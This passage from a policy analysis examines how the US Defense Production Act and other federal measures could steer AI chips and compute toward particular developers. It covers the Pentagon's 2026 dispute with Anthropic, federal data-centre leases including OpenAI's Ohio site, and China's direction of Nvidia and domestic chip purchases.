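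The Pentagon then signs that contract and marks it with a priority rating. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated orders. A DX rating, which the government reserves for its most urgent programmes, puts an order ahead of DO orders too. D must use the same rating when it buys what it needs for the contract, including from Nvidia, and Nvidia must pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

That duty applies only within the United States, so an American rating does not bind TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea. The order is therefore most useful for finished chips already in the United States, or for chips that Nvidia has not yet assigned to a customer.

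The regulation allows D to use rated orders only for the quantity of chips that the defence contract requires, and no earlier than the contract requires them. If the Pentagon's work needs 5,000 chips, the rating does not cover the other 45,000. D also needs specific permission to use a rating for production equipment, which could well include chips in a data centre. A government that wanted to speed up D's general research would need a defence contract large enough to justify all 50,000 chips.

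Nvidia generally has to accept the order on its usual terms and cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. Rozenshtein notes that a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Neither exception would help Nvidia if D paid the normal price, because Nvidia regularly sells these chips. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse.

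The cloud company now receives its chips late, which delays the developers who had planned to rent them. The company has little recourse against Nvidia, because section 707 protects a supplier from damages for breaking a contract to obey a priority order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception for exceptional hardship and appeal a refusal, but the order stands in the meantime. If the company does its own defence work, it can seek a rating for that work.

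It can also sue the government and argue that the defence purpose is a pretext. Section 101(a) lets the president judge what is "necessary or appropriate", so the case would be hard to win if D really was building something for the armed forces. It would be easier to win if the defence contract was small and the shipment large.

A cloud contract would work in much the same way. The Pentagon rates its contract with D, and D sends a rated order for capacity to a cloud provider, which must serve D before its unrated customers. As at Colossus 1, capacity could change hands faster than new chips arrive. But the provider might have to interrupt another developer's work to make room, and that developer would lose capacity it was already using rather than capacity it expected later.

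### When no defence contract stands behind the shipment

The government might want D to have all 50,000 chips simply because it considers D the best hope of staying ahead of China. The text of section 101(a) leaves some room for this, because it covers contracts the president considers necessary for national defence and does not require the government to be a party to them. The president could in principle decide that D's private purchase from Nvidia promotes national defence and give it priority.

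The president could instead use the allocation power to direct Nvidia to send a share of its output to D. The power also covers facilities, so it might support an order transferring the use of a rival's running data centre to D, which is close to what happens in the scenario *AI 2027*. Such orders would be much easier to challenge than a rating on a military contract, because officials have little experience with allocations and courts have had few chances to rule on the power's limits. If the order shaped the whole market for chips, the president would also have to make the findings in section 101(b).

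A priority order adds to the national total if it displaces a foreign buyer, but not if it displaces another American customer. *Trump's DPA Play*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, notes that Title I can make manufacturers serve domestic customers before foreign ones. In the invented example, the United States ends the quarter with 240 units of compute and China with 80. If a priority order sent A 10 units that were on their way to Chinese buyers, the totals would be 250 and 70, and the national ratio would rise from 3.0 to 3.6. Refusing an export licence would also deny China those chips, but Nvidia would then choose which customer got them.

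### The ultimatum to Anthropic

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The dispute was over the company's AI model, Claude, rather than chips. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

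Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government could make under Title I. It could demand priority for a product the company already sells, a well-established power that nobody in the dispute contested. It could also force the company to accept new work or new conditions, but the law on that is largely untested. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed the power to make companies accept orders for products those companies do not normally make. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it intended one, and that it did not.

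The most likely demand was for Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that the model would be the same and only the terms of sale would change, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, thought that neither argument was "a slam dunk".

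A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument was that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. The major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to read vast powers into ambiguous laws, weighed against that argument. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. Forced retraining might also violate free speech rights if a company's choices about how its model behaves count as expression, which the courts have not settled.

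Rozenshtein compares the case with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, and one judge refused its request because Congress had not granted the power. The Defense Production Act expressly grants the power to compel, so the government would have had a stronger legal case against Anthropic. Because disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order at once.

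When the deadline passed, President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. That left unresolved how far the Act applies to AI products. Rozenshtein had already noted that calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk contradicted calling its technology so essential that the government had to compel access to it.

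The dispute suggests that the government would have a stronger legal case for steering chips than for trying to change a model. Nvidia already sells the chips, so a rated order would change which customers it supplies first. A cloud provider could object more convincingly if the government wanted it to drop its normal conditions or build a service it did not offer.

The government can also influence companies by threatening an order without issuing one. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the prospect of a fight was enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A chip supplier might move a customer the government favours up the queue after a phone call from an official, which would leave no order to challenge or count.

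### What governments have used the Act for

In October 2023, President Biden used the Act's Title VII powers to collect information from AI developers. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety test results and protection of the model's parameters. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. These reports would have given the government a better picture of who had chips, but the order did not redirect any. Some Republicans called the reporting requirement overreach, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

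His own administration has used the Act mainly for minerals and energy. In March 2026 it extended the Energy Department's powers under Title I so the department could direct contracts for energy needs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the president issued five determinations under section 303 on 20 April, covering grid equipment and its supply chain; large-scale energy infrastructure; natural gas; coal and the power plants that run around the clock; and petroleum. In each, he found that the industry was essential to national defence, which let the Energy Department pay for more capacity.

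The grid determination matters most for AI. According to the determination, grid components are scarce and slow to arrive, and industry cannot fix this without government help. Data centres need the same equipment, as the unconnected substation at Colossus 1 showed. More transformers would let developers switch on chips they already own, but would not favour any particular developer unless the department also chose which sites received them. The determination on large-scale infrastructure is vague enough to cover power plants built for data centres, though the Federation expects officials to exclude wind and solar power.

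The determinations provided no new money. The Federation found three possible sources: the remainder of $1 billion that Congress gave the Act's programmes in 2025, ordinary appropriations for 2027, or another special budget law. The Energy Department also had $375 million for transformers and other grid components, but Congress had not appropriated it under the Act, so the department could use it only to support the work.

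Actual spending in the autumn went to fuel. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a new determination that waived some statutory requirements so the work could move faster.

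Experts doubted that the money would have much effect soon. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the energy adviser Tom Kloza said that American refineries had no spare capacity and needed months to restart old units. A subsidy for AI chips would face a similar delay while memory chips are in short supply.

Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money had gone to projects with Republican support, most recently a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. These projects may still have a defence purpose, but the conditions in Title III leave officials wide discretion over who gets paid, and an AI developer with allies in the White House could benefit from that.

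None of these measures gave a private AI developer priority for chips, and neither did the notable recent uses listed by the Congressional Research Service, which cover pandemic supplies, munitions, clean energy, minerals and domestic energy. This is only weak evidence that no such order exists, because the list covers prominent cases and the Pentagon routinely gives contracts priority ratings, including contracts for computing services. A developer with military work might have received some hardware that way without public notice. But no government is known to have used the Act to put one frontier developer ahead of another for a large shipment.

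### Should the Act steer computing power at all?

Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* lists a 2024 paper in which Joel Dodge suggests that the executive branch could use its existing powers under the Act to buy semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud. The government would own the computing power and could share it among researchers and smaller developers. It would not have to choose one private company to favour, and the plan resembles ordinary government purchasing more than an order to ship to D would.

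A priority-rated order for the public cloud would still need a defence purpose, and while chips are scarce it would still take them from another buyer. If the order were for 50,000 chips, the cloud company in the earlier example would wait just as long as if those chips had gone to D. The leading American developer might also lose some computing power to smaller users, which would reduce the leading-project ratio with China even though the national ratio stayed the same.

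In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning a tool for wartime mobilisation into a general means of intervening in the economy. He argues that a widening definition of national defence lets presidents subsidise the industries they favour. The energy awards of 2026 lend his argument some support. So does the pandemic, when administrations of both parties used the law to direct medical supplies, although that emergency was obvious.

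Supporters of the Act answer that markets do not provide for emergencies, and that a country that waits for a war to build capacity will build it too late. This is a better argument for Title III than for moving chips between developers. When a government pays for a memory or packaging plant, it adds capacity that the market may have undersupplied. To justify sending Nvidia's next shipment to D, however, officials would have to know that D will use the chips better than the customer who ordered them, and they have no obvious way to find that out. The case for redirecting chips is strongest when D needs them for a specific military task that the displaced customer could not do.

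## American support for particular developers

The US government has also helped AI companies without using the Defense Production Act. Since 2025 it has offered the industry federal land, lent money to power companies, bought shares in a chipmaker and exempted data-centre chips from a tariff. Most of this help is open to any company that qualifies. The main exception is a former uranium plant in Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to become the tenant.

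Public funding is small compared with private spending. As of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The $8.9 billion that the government put into the chipmaker Intel would cover less than five days of that spending.

### Land and power

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites that could hold AI data centres. In July it chose four of them to open to private companies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth, in Ohio, was not one of the four but has since become the largest project. The government leases out the land, and companies pay for the buildings and chips. Portsmouth and Paducah once enriched uranium, which takes a lot of electricity, and both still have strong links to the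 grid. According to WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026), the existing power lines at Portsmouth helped attract its developer.

The table converts each site's planned capacity into H100e at the rate OpenAI achieved at the end of 2025, about 0.9 million per gigawatt. Chips installed in 2028 or later will do more work per watt, so the real figures should be higher if the sites are finished.

| Site | Company chosen | Planned computing capacity | Rough compute (H100e) | State in the second half of 2026 |
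|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 8 GW | 7.3 million | First 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.2 GW | 1.1 million | No tenant announced in July |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 0.9 million | Lease under negotiation in July |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | Not stated | – | First operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
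| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | Not stated | – | First operation planned for fiscal 2029 |

None of this compute was due before fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The leases also lagged behind the announcements. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department was still working in late August to complete and sign the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. The department had turned down the proposals it had invited for Oak Ridge, at least for the time being, to concentrate on those two sites.

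Much can still change after a selection, as at Paducah. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded project of more than $100 billion to be completed in 2031, while Brookfield, the investment firm that will run the campus, gives 2032. A fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026) lists the data centre as opening as early as 2028, but its gas plant no earlier than 2032. If the data centre opens early, the campus will therefore depend on the existing grid and on batteries, which only store power. Kentucky's regulators must also approve the power contract. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the space in July.

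NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency in charge of nuclear weapons, held a competition and gave the engineering contractor Amentum the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, but stressed that this was not a final lease. The plan is to build a 1-gigawatt data centre and about 2 gigawatts of power generation on the site, using gas at first and nuclear reactors later.

The armed forces lease land on similar terms. The Army has given the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre company CyrusOne exclusive rights to negotiate for a total of about 2,600 acres (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). The companies would pay all costs, including the cost of removing the buildings at the end. In April 2026 the Air Force offered about 4,700 acres in Alaska (Jamison, 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center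 Development in Alaska*). In November the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases. The Army will discard proposals for a data centre without a power plant, and bidders have until 18 January 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

Carlyle, Brookfield and Amentum do not train frontier models, and they can rent to whichever developer pays most. Federal loans for power plants and the Defense Production Act determinations on grid equipment are even less targeted. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, meant to add more than 16 gigawatts to a grid that serves homes and factories as well as data centres. A $1 billion loan to Constellation comes closer to helping one company, because it helps finance the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft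 has agreed to buy.

### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

SB Energy, which is developing the Portsmouth site, belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. In March, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) set out plans for a 10-gigawatt data centre and 10 gigawatts of new generation to power it, nearly all from gas. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, as part of the $550 billion it had promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal. SB Energy would spend another $4.2 billion on transmission lines.

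In August OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of the site's capacity, counting only the power that reaches the computers. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing lines, and the rest needs new power plants and lines by 2032. OpenAI pays only for completed capacity. The whole project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, and part of the 8 gigawatts also depends on Nvidia. The first stage covers 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option on the other 3.75, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. In mid-October an assistant energy secretary was still promoting what "could be" the world's largest data centre (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

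The government contributes part of the land and its influence over the Japanese money and the power plants that money funds. SB Energy owns or controls the remaining land. Three weeks before the lease, *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would receive the government-controlled power. If that account is right, a cabinet member helped choose the developer, and Ohio is the closest known American case to steering compute towards a favoured company. The account comes from a trade publication, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Energy Department's explains how the developer was chosen.

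The first stage would still change OpenAI's position only slightly. If OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will rise from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 27 million at the end of 2028. If computation per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, the first stage's 800 megawatts of 2028 chips would supply about 1.8 million H100e, or 6 to 7 per cent of that total. Losing all of it would set OpenAI back about four weeks, by the delay formula. The full site would matter much more, because its 8 gigawatts is over four times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

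### Computing for science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Because the main American rivals all joined, membership gave none of them an obvious advantage over the others.

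The laboratories had already made deals with chip companies in October 2025. Argonne National Laboratory planned two machines with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice would have 100,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1. The department expected Equinox in the first half of 2026 but gave no date for Solstice. Oak Ridge agreed with AMD on two machines, Lux and Discovery, in a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. The companies supply the machines and much of the capital, the laboratory houses the machines, and both sides share the computing time.

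That last arrangement could help a company as well as science, because the supplier gets a site with electricity and a share of the machine. Neither Oracle nor AMD is a frontier developer, though Oracle rents capacity to OpenAI. If Oracle had half the capacity of a machine like Solstice and rented all of it to OpenAI, OpenAI would gain about 125,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of what it used at the end of 2025.

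The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024 to give academics and small companies free access to computing, data and models, with contributions from government agencies and firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft. An official task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version. In 2025 the foundation instead invited bids to run an operations centre with up to $35 million over five years, about as much as the four large technology companies planned to spend every 25 minutes in 2026. The resource can let a university group test an idea it couldn't otherwise afford to, but it doesn't offer enough computing power to train a frontier model.

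### The tax credit and the "backstop"

The advanced manufacturing investment credit refunds part of the cost of building a chip factory in the United States. Congress created it in 2022 at 25 per cent and raised it in 2025 to 35 per cent for factories that open after that year. To qualify, construction must begin by the end of 2026. The credit goes to manufacturers, so AI developers gain only if it eventually leads to more or cheaper chips.

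In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to widen the credit to AI data centres, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. If every dollar of the $725 billion planned for 2026 had qualified for the credit at 35 per cent, the Treasury would have given up about $254 billion. Most of that would have gone to companies that own data centres, and OpenAI would have benefited mainly through lower rents. No such extension of the credit is known to have followed.

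The letter drew wide attention only after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November. She mentioned a federal "backstop" when describing how the company might pay for its chips. This is a government guarantee, under which the public would repay the debt if OpenAI could not. Lenders would carry less risk, so they would be more willing to finance the chips and would charge less interest. On $250 billion of debt, one percentage point less interest would save $2.5 billion a year, even if the government never had to pay.

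Friar withdrew the remark within hours and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He confirmed that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. At the time OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

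Nvidia, a supplier, took on some of the risk for the Ohio site instead. Smith reported in July that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for the construction debt and the lease. Under the August terms, Nvidia promises credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, and a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) warned that the deal would revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble, in which a chip company finances its own customers and a failure could spread through the financial system. The government has not guaranteed the deal, but a large enough failure could put a future government under pressure to step in.

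### Shares in chipmakers and the tariff exemption

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in Intel for $8.9 billion, a stake of just under 10 per cent. It used $5.7 billion in factory grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had largely expected to receive anyway. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip-making machines.

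Intel designs mostly general-purpose processors and has only a small share of the AI chip market. The investment could matter for AI if Intel became a serious alternative to TSMC for manufacturing other companies' designs. That will probably take years, as WVXU reports that Intel has pushed back the planned opening of its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 and 2031. No additional AI compute can be attributed to the stake, which favours Intel over other chip manufacturers rather than one AI developer over another.

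The tariff exemption works faster. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, but exempted chips imported for American data centres. On a hypothetical $30,000 chip, the exemption saves the buyer $7,500. It depends only on how the chips will be used, so it benefits both Google and the companies that rent data centres to OpenAI. However, the exemption removes a cost that the same proclamation created, so it leaves American data centres no better off than before. Trump also asked for a report on the market for data-centre chips by July 2026 so that he could reconsider the terms.

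### Cost, speed and share

Electricity makes up a small part of the cost of AI computing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated in the final part of its series *Compute in America* that a data centre built with H100s cost about $45,000 per chip. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year. Electricity adds about 5 per cent, so free electricity would save roughly $560 a year per chip. Leaving a chip idle for a year for lack of power wastes as much money as 20 years of its electricity bills, so federal sites are valuable mainly if they let developers start using their chips sooner.

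IFP estimates that a new transmission line takes ten years to build on average, and reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. A site with spare transmission capacity can avoid waiting for a new line in its early stages, as OpenAI expects to do in Ohio, but it will still have to wait for turbines if it needs new gas plants.

Building sooner can increase a developer's share of compute only if rivals do not get the same help. A tax credit or tariff exemption open to all leaves each developer's share roughly unchanged, although the biggest spenders receive the most. A lease to Brookfield or Carlyle helps a landlord, and the eventual tenant may have to pay the market price. The Ohio deal could change OpenAI's share because it gives the company the whole site for 20 years.

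It is hard to know what would have happened without the government's involvement. OpenAI might have rented the same amount of compute elsewhere in 2028, in which case the federal site changed the location and perhaps the price. It might have found the capacity a year later, in which case the site saved it a year. Or another developer might have taken the Ohio site, so that the government's part in choosing the tenant moved compute from one rival to another. The announcements are consistent with all three possibilities. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI made OpenAI a likely tenant regardless of what officials wanted, and Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that a developer can obtain a great deal of compute within weeks without government help.

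If the companies whose Oak Ridge proposals the Energy Department turned down built elsewhere just as quickly, federal land probably made little difference. This comparison would be imperfect, since the department did not explain why it preferred the other sites, and the rejected projects may have been weaker from the start. A list of announced projects also omits any private projects that lost turbines, builders or chips to the favoured ones.

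India and South Korea are simpler examples of direct allocation. In 2025 the Indian government awarded Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 H100 chips for about six months to train a national language model. That August, South Korea chose five teams to build national models and rented blocks of roughly 500 to 1,000 chips for those that lacked their own. It dropped two of the teams after a review in January 2026. For small teams, these awards probably determined whether they could train large models. The amounts are tiny by frontier standards. Sarvam's chips come to about a quarter of one per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

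### The argument over targeted support

In early 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where the government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants so that companies could build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, developers would commit to much stronger protection against theft.

The argument rests on a market failure. If Chinese state hackers stole a leading model, they could wipe out much of the benefit of an American lead in compute. Developers know this, but a company that spends the time and money needed to stop such hackers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. IFP says faster access to power is the most valuable thing the government can offer. A developer that received it could improve its security without falling behind.

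A government could also require strong security of every frontier developer. That would cover developers outside the zones, and none would receive a public subsidy for protecting its own property. IFP defends the zones partly on practical grounds. It says that companies lack the expertise to stop the best state hackers without help from the intelligence agencies, and that the president could begin the bargain with powers he already has. A general rule is the better remedy if Congress will pass one, because the zones, though easier to start, protect only the models kept inside them.

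Favouritism is a more serious worry, and the awards to Republican-backed energy projects that Roll Call reported give it some basis. Supporters of targeted help can point to open competitions with published criteria, such as the one NNSA held for Savannah River, but that competition chose a landlord rather than a developer. A public competition does little to prevent favouritism when the landlord or a cabinet secretary later picks the developer in private.

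Large zones may also entrench the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so hardly any developer could fill 5 gigawatts alone. A zone could avoid entrenching the leaders by renting to several developers and reserving some capacity for researchers, which would also make it less dependent on any one company's success. The Ohio site, by contrast, will have a single developer and a single chip supplier. Sacks's argument against a bailout applies here too: if other American developers can replace one that fails, the country has little reason to give any of them special protection.

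The public may bear risk even when a project is privately funded. A power plant takes longer to pay for itself than a data centre stays useful, as IFP notes, so someone must cover the cost if the tenant leaves early. Public money is still safer in power than in a developer's chips, as long as the plant can serve the wider grid. A power plant or grid connection remains useful to other customers, while a guarantee on chips leaves the government with hardware that ages quickly.

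The sites also burden people who live nearby. Cook cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026 in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. IFP recommends building on federal land partly because local authorities have less control over it. This can save years of delay, but residents lose their means of bargaining over noise, water and power prices.

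The federal government has so far bargained mainly over electricity bills. In its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the administration asks technology companies to supply or buy their own power and pay for the grid upgrades they need. In Ohio, OpenAI has promised to protect local electricity customers, limit its water use, favour local workers and put $40 million into a community fund. None of its published commitments addresses the theft of its models.

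## Chinese support and direction for particular developers

A Chinese developer that wants Nvidia chips needs both an American export licence and its own government's approval. Beijing has used this approval to limit how far Chinese companies depend on American suppliers, while provinces and cities pay part of the cost of computing, often on condition that the chips are Chinese. Several bodies run these measures, and they don't always favour the same companies.

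| Means | Who decides | Date | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings against foreign chips | Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | July to September 2025 | Nvidia's customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba |
| Approval of H200 purchases | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Summer 2026 | ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
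| Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips | Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Autumn 2025 | Operators of large data centres |
| Compute vouchers | City governments such as Shanghai's | July 2025 | Mostly smaller companies that rent computing power |
| Investment funds | The state-backed "Big Fund" for semiconductors | Third phase since May 2024 | Chip and memory makers, and possibly DeepSeek |
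| National computing network | NDRC and three other bodies | Since February 2022 | Data-centre operators, including Huawei Cloud |

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the chip's arithmetic speed at about 15 per cent of the H200's, but its fast memory made it good at inference. The United States stopped sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and Nvidia denied there were any.

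The summons was public, but officials pressed buyers in private. They warned against the H20 that year, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In September the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

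Judging by Nvidia's sales, Beijing's warnings probably worked, though buyers also had reason to fear that Washington would change its policy again. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but Washington's restrictions covered most of that quarter. In the next quarter, when Nvidia could get licences, its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported only about $50 million of H20 sales. She blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

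President Trump agreed in late 2025 to sales of the H200, a much faster chip. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Beijing had urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead. By July, the government was planning to let selected companies buy limited numbers, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. One unnamed source told Feng that Alibaba was among them. Feng also cites a report in The Information that officials had told ByteDance and DeepSeek to expect approval. Each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of chips for training while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

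The first H200 deliveries came in August. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) gives the same number and says a few other companies were expected to follow. The two articles appear to draw on the same unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm each other.

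According to James, the NDRC decides case by case, and Washington has licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, most of which must stay outside mainland China. A company in ByteDance's position could therefore install 10,000 at home and perhaps 90,000 abroad. This would give it more computing power without making data centres in China dependent on Nvidia. But the plan needs American cooperation, and Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Commerce Department announced a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips overseas.

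Nvidia's revenue suggests that many more chips followed. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports H200 sales to China of $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or four times the August deliveries. Those chips would provide less than 5 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved. By late November, Beijing's permission therefore did little to help Chinese developers obtain H200s, whatever the NDRC decided.

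### Making Chinese chips cheaper

Chinese companies had practical reasons to resist buying Chinese chips. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon used 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. After ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained about the cost, local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones.

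A half-price tariff more than makes up for the extra electricity. If a Chinese system uses 1.3 to 1.5 times as much power as an Nvidia system, its electricity bill at half price is 65 to 75 per cent of the Nvidia system's bill at full price. But electricity was only about 5 per cent of the cost of an American data centre built with H100s. On that basis, the discount would save the owner of a Chinese system about 3 or 4 per cent of its total costs, far too little to make up for months lost to immature software. The discount matters more to a company that has already decided to buy Chinese chips.

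News agencies, again citing unnamed people, reported in November 2025 that the central government had also used a blunter method, ordering state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. Private data centres could still use foreign chips.

Chinese cities issue compute vouchers to developers that rent computing power. The developer uses the voucher to pay part of its bill, and the city reimburses the data centre. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of these vouchers, which would cover Anthropic's reported rent for Colossus 1 for two days. Vouchers can help a start-up test a product, but they are too small to change which company leads. Because each city designs its own scheme, the vouchers also spread public money over many developers.

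State investment funds have far more money, and most of it goes to manufacturers. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, began its third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fund put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT. The paper also predicts that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will hold back Chinese AI chips more than a lack of processors, so money for CXMT could eventually add to the country's total compute.

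### DeepSeek between Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1 and the earlier V3 relied on Nvidia's H800 chip. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's links to other chips, and American rules blocked further sales from October 2023.

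After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025. The training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent a team of engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Ascend chips for inference. The newspaper's unnamed sources gave these problems as the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May. Patel and colleagues also write that Huawei chips delayed the model. They add that DeepSeek was still running most of its inference on Western hardware in September 2025.

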